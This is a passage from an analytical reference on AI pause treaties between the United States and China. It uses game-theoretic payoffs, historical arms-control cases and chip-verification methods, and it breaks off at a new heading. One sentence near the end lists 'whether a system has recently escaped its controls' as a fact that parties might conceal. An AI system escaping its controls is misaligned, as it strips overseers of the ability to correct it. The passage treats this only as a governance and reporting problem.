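Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. A country that stayed out got the same climate benefits as the members without having to cut its emissions, and the treaty contained no trade measures against it. Months before the treaty was finished, the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 against any deal that bound the United States without binding developing countries in the same period. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

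Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and by 2011 its emissions were far above its target. A member that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. This penalty applied only to countries that stayed in the treaty, and any member could leave with a year's notice. Canada gave notice in December 2011.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, eventually gained every country in the world as a member. Members had to stop buying these chemicals, mainly CFCs, from non-members, and later had to stop selling to them too. Each new member therefore made staying out more costly. The protocol was to take effect only after at least 11 countries, with two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

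Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to cover the added cost of switching. The members set the fund at $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

In the example with ten countries, the four members could pay a fifth country the 0.7 it gives up by joining. Each would contribute 0.175 and end up with 0.325 instead of 0.2. But each would get more, 1.2, by leaving and letting the others pay. Payments can therefore widen a coalition only if the countries that pay have some other reason to stay. The donors to Montreal's fund had such a reason, because the trade restrictions applied to them too.

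A rival explanation of Montreal's success is that restraint was cheap. Substitutes for CFCs were on the way, and DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell them. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if it acted alone. If the cost of a cut in the example fell from 1 to 0.25, every country would act on its own and the treaty would hardly matter. Members hardly ever had to use the trade restrictions, which fits this explanation but is also what we would expect if the threat of restrictions worked.

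Cheap substitutes explain the behaviour of the United States better than that of China and India, which refused to join until they were offered money. Both explanations are probably partly right, for different countries. The greater worry for AI is how much governments would have to give up. The most capable AI systems have no close substitute, so a pause would be more like Kyoto in what it asks of governments, and would need Montreal's penalties and payments even more.

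### Who gives up what first

A treaty can offer every party a good final outcome and still fail because of what one of them must do before reaching it. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, on behalf of the United States, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines onward. The United States, the only country with the bomb, would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the authority and its inspectors were in place. By then, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory, given up the chance to build its own bomb, and lost its veto over punishments for violations.

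Five days later, Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union with the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy the weapons and then agree on controls. The United States would have lost its advantage before it could check on the Soviet Union. Each side wanted the other to take the risk first. Even if the United States had fully kept its promise, its scientists would still have known how to make a bomb, while Soviet scientists would not yet have made one. The Soviet Union refused the American plan and tested its first bomb in 1949.

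Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan. If they are right, a better sequence would not have saved it, but the sequence offered gave him no reason to reconsider.

The same problem would arise in an AI deal that required China to stop its largest training runs first, with the United States following once inspectors were satisfied. Under Gan's payoffs, China would get 2.5 if the United States followed and 0.6 if it didn't, compared with 1.0 from a race, so it would need to be at least 21 per cent sure that the United States would follow. That threshold depends on how dangerous China thinks a race is. If it puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 0.2 instead of Gan's 0.4, racing is worth 1.6 and the threshold rises to 53 per cent. Splitting the deal into smaller steps that both sides take at the same time would reduce what either could lose at each step.

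### Would China accept second place?

Barrett's free-rider problem mostly disappears between two countries when either can bring the agreement down by refusing. China can't free-ride by refusing, because its refusal would lead to a race. A more serious obstacle, which Simon Goldstein and Salib raise, is that a pause might keep China permanently in second place.

Gan's formulas can show when China would rationally refuse such a pause. Under them, a joint pause is worth 0.7 + 3.6s to a country left with a share s of strategic control. If China expects a race to give it half of control, the race is worth 1.0 to it. Because a race is so dangerous, China should then accept any pause that leaves it with more than about 8 per cent of control, even though that is a very distant second place. But if it puts the risk of catastrophe in a race at 0.2, it should refuse any share below 25 per cent. Goldstein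 and Salib's claim therefore makes most sense if Beijing worries less about catastrophe than Gan's example assumes, or if it cares about rank for its own sake.

According to Mahmood's newspaper column *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026), some US policymakers believe the United States should extend its lead over China to as much as two years before negotiating. By some estimates, the lead is now six to twelve months. These policymakers think that closing loopholes in export controls could convince China that a deal soon would be better than a more lopsided one later.

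In the model, a larger American lead changes the terms of a deal without making one easier to reach. If both countries put the risk in a race at 0.2 and each expects half of control from a race, both would accept a pause that gives China anything from 25 to 75 per cent. If China expects only 30 per cent from a race, the acceptable range is equally wide but runs from 7 to 57 per cent. China will take less, but the United States insists on more because it has less to fear from a race. Building a larger lead means racing for longer before a pause, and it helps only if the terms are fixed and bad for China, as they would be if the pause froze both countries where they stood.

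Mahmood objects that past arms control worked only between equals. The main American and Soviet or Russian treaties did set equal caps on warheads or missile defences. But Mahmood allows an exception when one country accepts a worse position because it cannot win the competition, and the policymakers want China to conclude that it cannot win. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a partial precedent. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, attributes it to a shift in incentives, since Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. Japan accepted three fifths of the British and American tonnage in large warships, but gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. So a rising power may accept second place for a while, but not necessarily the "permanent" second place in Goldstein and Salib's argument.

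### Throttling as a threat

Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten China with "throttling", which would mean restricting trade that China needs, most obviously in chips and rented computing power. This is a two-country version of the Montreal Protocol's trade penalty, and it faces four objections.

The first is that it may hurt the United States too much to be believed. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes how both countries escalated trade and technology restrictions in 2025 and then negotiated to roll them back. By the end of the year, the Trump administration was holding back new export controls, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting the truce. China also has leverage through rare earths, minerals that many industries depend on. Michael McFaul's *How To Manage Tech Competition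 with China* (2026) estimates that decoupling the two economies would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. A threat limited to chips would cost much less, and the United States has since shown that it will tighten chip controls. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department did so the same week the two presidents met in November. The new rule also covers overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

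Second, the throttling has to stop if China signs, because a restriction that hurts China as much inside an agreement as outside it gives China no reason to join. Yet many supporters of the throttling want it whether or not China signs. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, describes the view of Anthropic and many "tech hawks" that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China is slowed in parallel. A government persuaded by this argument would find it hard to promise China an end to the controls.

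China could also make enough of its own chips that the threat no longer works. Rhodium estimates how far the stock of AI computing power in the United States will exceed what Chinese firms can use in 2030, under two American policies. One lets Chinese firms rent computing power through large American cloud companies, and the other enforces strict controls on rentals, smuggling and chip sales.

| US policy | If China's chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
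| --- | --- | --- |
| Rental through US companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production grows slowly, strict controls more than triple the American advantage, and China has a lot to lose by refusing a deal. If it grows quickly, the difference is between 3 and 5. Opponents of the controls, including Jensen Huang, the former head of the chip maker Nvidia, argue that the controls speed up China's move to self-reliance. If they are right, keeping the controls in place for a long time would gradually weaken the threat.

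Finally, a threat could confirm Beijing's suspicion that the United States wants to contain China. In September 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". In Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Scott Singer interprets this response partly as fierce opposition to American containment. A Chinese leader who might sign a pause for safety's sake could find it harder to sign the same pause under threat. The payoff calculation omits this effect, and it is hard to know how much weight it deserves.

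### Paying a rival to join

A side payment is money, technology, access or trade terms given to a party so that joining is in its interest. It avoids the resentment that a threat causes. Chips are the most obvious side payment for the United States to offer China. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, describes a deal from August 2025 that let Nvidia and another American chip maker, AMD, resume selling advanced AI chips to China in return for paying 15 per cent of the revenue to the US Treasury. By December the administration had also approved sales of the more powerful H200. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that the United States got little in return. These sales were wasted as a side payment, because China did not have to limit its AI development to receive the chips.

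Chips are also an awkward inducement because the recipient can use them against the supplier. In the unequal version of Gan's game, China expects 30 per cent of control both in a pause and in a race. It gets 1.78 from pausing and 0.52 from racing, so an agreement is worth 1.26 to it. Suppose the United States offers a shipment of chips that is worth 0.2 to China during the pause but would raise its share in a race to 45 per cent. Before the chips arrive, the offer makes joining more attractive, since China's gain from the agreement rises to 1.46 (1.98 minus 0.52). Once they have arrived, leaving would bring China 0.88 instead of 0.52, so its gain from staying falls to 1.10, which is less than the 1.26 it would have gained without the chips.

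Chips that China already owns are the hardest for the United States to use as an inducement. It would be safer to offer something the United States can stop providing, such as rented computing power in American data centres or a yearly share of the revenue from AI. China would immediately see that this also gives the United States leverage over it, which may be one reason why Chinese firms have bought so few chips. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tried to build up its own supply.

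Sharing benefits poses a similar difficulty. Access to an American model for medicine or industry would make a pause more attractive to China, but it could also help Chinese companies build competing models. American officials already accuse them of training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Sharing the products of AI, such as new drugs, gives away less of the capability than sharing the models.

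Side payments may work better with third countries. If only the United States and China paused, other countries would enjoy the lower risk, and some could earn money by hosting hidden data centres for one of the two. American rules from November require licences to export chips to five more countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where the risk of diversion to China is high. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, recommended using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". Supplying chips only to countries that join would come close to the Montreal formula. The penalty for staying out would be large as long as members control most of the supply, and such countries are less likely than China to use the chips to build a rival frontier programme.

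### What the two governments have agreed so far

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026. Their governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence". It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The leaders also extended a trade truce by two months. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

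Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said beforehand that the dialogue would include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, and afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends the understanding Joe Biden and Xi reached in Lima in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump also spoke against global rules for AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. The disputes over chips and export controls remained open, and the two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

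Sceptics had expected roughly this outcome. Before the September summit, Kevin Allison predicted "at best, a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks" in Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues' *AI Safety* (2026), a collection of comments from the Center for European Policy Analysis. Allison expected no more because the two governments define risk differently, and Beijing's main concern is protecting the Communist Party. Elly Rostoum recalled that the two countries had agreed in the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other, and that little of that deal remained.

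Hopeful commentators put more weight on the working relationships than on the terms. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the new mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy (quoted in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Emily Otto, another contributor to the Center for European Policy Analysis collection, sees common ground in the fear of losing control of AI, since either country would try frantically to stop a system that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction.

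The hotline is weak evidence that the parties will join. It requires almost nothing of them and neither country gives up any capability for it, so even two governments determined to race would sign. The exchange of testing methods could matter more. China's willingness to accept an unequal pause depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks a race is. Singer thinks Beijing's position may well change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Better tests would help them see such signs, if they are there. Such signs may well also change the position of Trump, who has repeatedly played down the danger.

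Leicht is more pessimistic about any agreement made in advance. Leicht argues that no major AI power has much reason to offer terms the others could accept, and that inspections would expose secrets that both the United States and China increasingly guard. Leicht instead expects leaders to make narrow deals in a hurry, after a costly race or a serious misuse of AI has changed their incentives. One model is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with a single danger from a single country, won the support of China and Russia as well as the United States, and did not last.

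## How much monitoring makes cheating unprofitable

Under Gan's payoffs, a government that has joined a pause gets C = 2.5 by keeping it and T = 3.2 from a secret breakout that its rival never answers, so without monitoring it would cheat. Monitoring makes the breakout risky, because if inspectors find it in time and the rival restarts its own programme, both countries race and the cheat gets only R = 1.0.

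### The detection threshold

Let q be the chance that inspectors find a breakout in time. Breaking out is then worth 3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q on average, or 3.2 − 2.2q. Keeping the pause is worth 2.5, so it is the better choice when q is above 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 per cent. For other payoffs, q must be at least (T − C) / (T − R), where T is the payoff from a breakout that isn't found in time, C the payoff from keeping the pause, and R the payoff from a breakout that is found in time.

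The threshold is well below half because, compared with keeping the pause, a country gains only 0.7 if its breakout succeeds but loses 1.5 if it fails. S, the payoff of a country that waits while its rival advances, doesn't appear in the formula because it affects how much a government fears its rival's cheating, but not its own incentive to cheat.

Monitoring can deter a breakout without being likely to catch one. At the threshold, a government that breaks out still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. It might try because it overestimates its secrecy, or because its leaders value control more than other governments realise. Gan also assumes that governments care only about average payoffs, but a leader who likes to gamble could break out even when complying has the higher average payoff. Showing only that cheating is unprofitable may therefore not satisfy a defence ministry that wants to know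 how often cheating would succeed.

### False accusations

Gan assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent country. The following calculation, which is this reference's own, drops that assumption. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that, although both countries comply, one wrongly accuses the other and the race resumes. Keeping the pause is then worth 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.0, or 2.35. For cheating to be unprofitable, a breakout must be worth no more than that, so q must be at least 0.85 / 2.2, or about 39 per cent. Here q is the probability that a breakout ends in a race for any reason, including an accusation that is right only by luck.

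Each extra 10 points of false accusations raises the threshold by about 7 points, because monitoring deters cheating only to the extent that the guilty fare worse than the innocent. A stricter test can therefore deter less. Suppose one test ends 40 per cent of breakouts and 5 per cent of honest pauses. The threshold is then 35 per cent, so the test makes cheating unprofitable. A stricter version ends 50 per cent of breakouts but also 30 per cent of honest pauses, which raises the threshold to 52 per cent and makes cheating profitable.

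Harsher penalties have a similar drawback. If an accused country faces a penalty of 1 as well as the race, the threshold without false accusations falls from 32 to 22 per cent. But an innocent country then loses 2.5 from a false accusation instead of 1.5, and may prefer not to join.

It is better to check an alarm before acting on it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest doing this to enforce American export controls. A cheap automatic check on each chip's location would run all the time, and an anomaly would lead to a video inspection or a visit. The second check filters out false alarms, but it takes time, and a country may not have much time if a rival's breakout is under way.

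### What the parties will pay for

Inspectors have to find a breakout within the response window, the time the other country has to detect and answer it before it becomes decisive. If the follower breaks out at the start of the pause, the window is the 12 months it needs to catch up. Gan assumes the same window for a breakout by the leader.

Gan measures monitoring by its intensity, m, the expected number of true findings per month that inspection would produce against a cheating party. At an intensity of 0.05, inspectors have roughly a 5 per cent chance each month of finding the breakout, so the chance that they find nothing for 12 months is about 0.95^12, or 54 per cent. Gan lets a finding come at any moment instead of once a month, so the chance of finding nothing in a window of w months becomes e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. With m at 0.05 and w at 12, this gives 55 per cent.

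Deterrence requires the chance of finding nothing to be at most 68 per cent, so m × w must be at least 0.383, the natural logarithm of 2.2 / 1.5. With a 12-month window, the minimum is 0.0319 findings a month. Four inspections a year would be enough if each had an independent 9 per cent chance of finding the breakout. Monitoring at this rate would take 31 months on average to find a breakout that needs only 12 months to succeed, but it would still deter the attempt.

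The cost of monitoring sets the upper bound. Each country pays 27m, so the minimum intensity costs each of them 0.86. This leaves each with 1.64 from the pause, compared with 1.0 from a race, so both would join. A country pays the same amount whether or not it later cheats, so the cost affects its decision to join but not its temptation to cheat. Each country would pay at most the 1.5 it gains from a pause over a race, which buys 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556 findings a month.

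The example passes both tests, since 0.0319 is below 0.0556, but monitoring uses up 57 per cent of what the countries gain from cooperating. The figure of 27 is only an illustration. If it were above 47, no amount of monitoring would pass both tests.

The two countries also couldn't justify much more monitoring than the minimum. At 0.0556 findings a month, a breakout would still succeed 51 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take 0.192 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, more than twice what the pause is worth to it. With these inputs, an agreement that both sides join freely can make a breakout unprofitable on average, but can't make it unlikely to succeed.

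False accusations mostly affect the upper bound on monitoring intensity. If honest and cheating countries face the same 10 per cent risk of false accusation, the minimum intensity stays at 0.0319, because false accusations ruin breakouts as often as they ruin honest pauses. But the gain from joining falls to 1.35, which lowers the maximum intensity that either country will pay for to 0.05.

The same calculation gives very different answers for other payoffs. Each row below changes one of Gan's inputs and keeps the 12-month window and the cost of 27.

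| Inputs | Detection needed | Minimum findings a month | Most a country will pay for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gan's example | 32% | 0.0319 | 0.0556 |
| Lone-breakout risk 0.3 instead of 0.2 | 12% | 0.0104 | 0.0556 |
| Control value 8 instead of 4 | 50% | 0.0578 | 0.0778 |
| Race risk 0.2 instead of 0.4 | 44% | 0.0479 | 0.0333 |
| Country expecting 30% of control | 53% | 0.0629 | 0.0467 |

The last two cases fail. A government that thinks a race is only half as dangerous as Gan supposes needs closer monitoring, because falling back into a race is less of a punishment. It will also pay less for that monitoring, because the pause is worth less to it. This makes a deal harder to reach before both governments take the danger seriously.

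In the last row, the weaker country needs the most monitoring, while the stronger country slightly prefers restraint even without monitoring. Inspecting only the weaker country would save money, but China seems very unlikely to agree to that.

Shortening the window from 12 months to 6 doubles the minimum in Gan's example to 0.0638, and the deal fails. The window shortens during a pause as computing power grows, so these results hold only for a single date.

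### When inspection itself is a threat

Gan's cost term covers monitoring resources such as staff and equipment. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard these costs as usually negligible next to the costs of arming and war. They think the main obstacle to arms control is what inspectors learn while looking for violations. Gan acknowledges that the model leaves out this security risk.

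In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm secretly, and the other can watch it, attack it or arm in response. If inspections revealed only whether the first state was complying, the two could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the first state would allow enough inspection to make cheating unprofitable. But inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. For some weapons and some rivals, no level of openness meets both conditions.

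Closer inspection of one country can make the other harder to deter. Suppose that what American inspectors learn in Chinese data centres raises the value of an American breakout from Gan's 3.2 to 4.0. China's inspectors would then need a 50 per cent chance of detecting a breakout to deter it, and the minimum monitoring would rise from 0.0319 to 0.0578, above the 0.0556 that the parties will accept.

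Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow with the help of Iraqi opponents. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

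Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. In effect, the United States had accused Iraq falsely, partly because of the trade-off. A country that refuses an inspection may be cheating or protecting something else, and its rival often can't tell which. An AI agreement that treated every refusal as a violation would have the same problem.

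Coe and Vaynman also find this trade-off in the period between the world wars. Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it didn't want France or anyone else to know. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 avoided this problem by limiting large warships, which take years to build and are hard to hide. Spies and newspapers could count them, so no country had to let in inspectors.

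Governments have often settled for limiting what they can already see. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, gives the example of the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests, which left out underground tests, the one kind that would have required intrusive verification. This suggests that the first limits on AI might apply to the largest data centres because they are the easiest to see, whether or not they are the most dangerous.

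Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside inspector could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complies. That works only if both sides believe the inspector is impartial and free of the other side's spies. They also expect better remote sensing to help, as satellites did in the Cold War. They expect open societies to reach agreements more easily with each other than with closed ones, but that doesn't help much with the United States and China.

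Their theory is less able to explain why the same two rivals reach an agreement in one decade but not another. In a 2026 book, Vaynman looks at domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader. During such periods, states that expect deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

### Two treaties, with and without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of violating it can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

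The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, became one of its three depositaries, and then expanded its own biological weapons programme into the largest in history. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, many of them for Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the real cause but couldn't prove it, and the programme went on. Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

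Without inspections, an honest country also couldn't show that it was complying. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were still making them.

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, while each side's inspectors checked the other's work.

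The inspections took years to design. As Coe and Vaynman recount, the United States first proposed visits to any missile site at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept such visits itself, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial secrets. Both sides ultimately accepted more limited access. At a Soviet plant that made both banned and permitted missiles, a sensor at the exit showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but the United States judged that it would see enough.

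The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of having tested a banned missile from about 2008, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. So the treaty held during the inspection period and broke down years later. Relations between the two governments had also become much worse by then, and it is hard to say whether that or the end of inspections mattered more.

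The contrast between the two treaties makes inspections look more effective than they are. Missiles are large, and only a few factories make them, whereas a biological weapons plant can look much like a vaccine plant. Inspectors with the same powers might have found every missile and still missed Biopreparat. Negotiators spent more than six years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose American biodefence and business secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the system offered too little transparency and security.

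A proposal for AI has to specify what inspectors would look at. Large data centres are easy to count, as missile factories are, but the work inside them is harder to check. As in biology, the same equipment can serve harmless or dangerous work, because the same chips can train either kind of model.

### What inspectors could learn about declared chips

Inspectors could start counting chips in declared data centres as soon as governments let them in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of possible checks, classes physical inspection as "currently deployable", although it takes a lot of labour and can't run continuously. The review also reports that the strictest level of one scheme for auditing AI, which includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, isn't feasible yet.

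A location check would let inspectors track chips between visits. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance to the chip. According to Avellar and Grunewald, developers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is working on one for its newer Blackwell chips. They estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

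Location checks also expose relatively little. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version that would let a chip prove it is in a permitted area without revealing where, serving the same purpose as the exit sensor for missiles. But location checks work only when a chip is running and connected to a network, and they don't show what the chip is computing.

A House committee voted unanimously in March 2026 for a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. If the bill became law, governments would gain practical experience with these checks before any treaty. Still, catching a smuggling ring is much easier than catching a government with its own chip engineers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the cheater is a well-funded state, and argues that chips would probably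 need better protection against tampering before a rival could rely on them.

### What inspectors could learn about training

Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep a register of their work so that inspectors can check what declared chips are doing. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs to see whether the register is accurate, then add up the chip hours to check that too few are left over for a forbidden training run. The reruns would have to be done on computers that both governments trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

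*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding part of this problem by recording the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world. The recordings would be raw evidence of how the data centre uses its chips, but inspectors would still need further methods to show from them that the declared work is genuine and complies with the rules.

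A cruder method is to slow down the connections between groups of chips. In one of Scher and Thiergart's examples, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything else. They could still run existing models for users, which requires little data transfer, but they could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in training a new model. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to any code, so this may be one of the better tradeoffs between transparency and security. It would suit a pause that lets people keep using existing models.

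Testing the models themselves is less promising for now. Secure hardware can help show that inspectors are testing the model they asked for, but researchers are still at an early stage in working out which tests would show that a model is dangerous.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. This is encouraging if the obstacle is engineering, but governments will resist physical access if the obstacle is secrecy.

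*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, starts from the need to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. A ban on training runs above a certain size is already close to a checkable claim, unlike a ban on "dangerous research". The paper also reports that the possible methods differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both governments will take more research and testing.

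### Hardware that both sides could trust

More ambitious proposals would put a secure processor next to each AI chip to report on the chip's work, or block forbidden work, without revealing anything else. If this succeeded, it would largely remove the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Making rivals trust it may take longer. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that commercial security chips aren't built for such high stakes, and that a suspicious government may fear a hidden weakness in any design it didn't help create. They suggest that the two sides either design the device together or each supply a processor, with the device locking itself if the processors' outputs differ.

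Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking one finished device in a thousand for thorough testing. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would include at least one of them 63 per cent of the time. That is about twice Gan's detection threshold, but the tests would still have to identify the device as compromised. A cheat with other chips might not need these devices at all.

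### Chips that nobody has declared

Everything so far concerns chips that inspectors know about. Focusing only on these chips is dangerous, as the International Atomic Energy Agency learned in Iraq. Before 1991, its inspectors concentrated on particular facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. Afterwards, the agency began to look at each country's nuclear activities as a whole.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment usually makes it stand out on satellite images. In one test, a program that searched such images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government were actively hiding a site,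 even one with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

Some proposals would require inspectors to find much smaller clusters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China that, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Satellites can't detect clusters nearly that small. As better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous system, more of these small clusters will matter.

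Tracking chips may be easier than searching for buildings. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the specialised memory, and one firm makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record new chips as they leave. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this sufficient for new chips for now, because nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips.

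The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15 per cent of the total in specific data centres. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies may well know more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, which would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

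Gan's formula doesn't capture this difficulty, because it assumes that every month brings a new chance of finding the breakout. That is reasonable for a site that inspectors can visit or observe, but more visits to declared sites won't reveal a breakout somewhere else. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a breakout would happen where inspectors could find it. To deter cheating, they would then have to find 64 per cent of the breakouts within their reach, which takes 0.084 findings a month, again more than the parties will pay for. If inspectors do as much monitoring as the parties will pay for, there must be at least a 65 per cent chance that the breakout is within their reach to deter cheating.

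That percentage depends on how a government would choose to cheat, so the satellite tests and chip counts don't give it. A rating such as the "high" effectiveness that Avellar and Grunewald assign to inspections and location checks doesn't either. Two governments could share a view of how well every device works and still disagree about whether the agreement deters cheating, because each makes its own guess about how much the other has left undeclared.

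## Whether parties will report truthfully

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but an AI agreement would also depend on facts that are much harder to observe, such as how capable an unreleased model is, what a safety measure costs, or whether a system has recently escaped its controls. Each party knows these facts about itself and can choose what to tell the others.

By the revelation principle, if any rules can bring about an outcome, then rules under which everyone reports honestly can bring it about too. So for each fact that a proposal needs parties to report, an analyst can assume that everyone else is honest and work out what one party would gain from its most profitable lie. If that party would gain anything, the proposal won't work as described.

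| Fact | What the rules do with it | Lie that pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Restrict the most capable models | Understate it |
| Capability | Give better terms to the stronger party | Overstate it |
| Compute | Set the same fixed limit for everyone | Understate it |
| Compute | Set each cap as a share of current compute | Overstate it |
| Cost of safety | Compensate or exempt those with high costs | Overstate it |
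| Incidents | Restrict a developer after an incident | Hide them |

One treaty's rules can give a government reason to overstate its compute, while another's can give it reason to understate it, so whether it would report honestly depends on the treaty as well as on the government.

Whether a company will report a dangerous incident depends on how the penalty for reporting compares with the penalty for being caught hiding it. Suppose a company that reports an incident loses 5 units through restrictions and bad publicity, while a company caught hiding one loses 20. Reporting is better if the chance of getting caught is above 25 per cent. If the company loses 5 either way, hiding is better unless it is sure to get caught. American aviation regulators encourage reporting by waiving penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. The channel for AI incidents that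 the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 has no known equivalent to this waiver. A government that used the channel would reveal a weakness to its rival, and would probably do so only when it needed the rival's help or restraint.

### A cap based on reported compute

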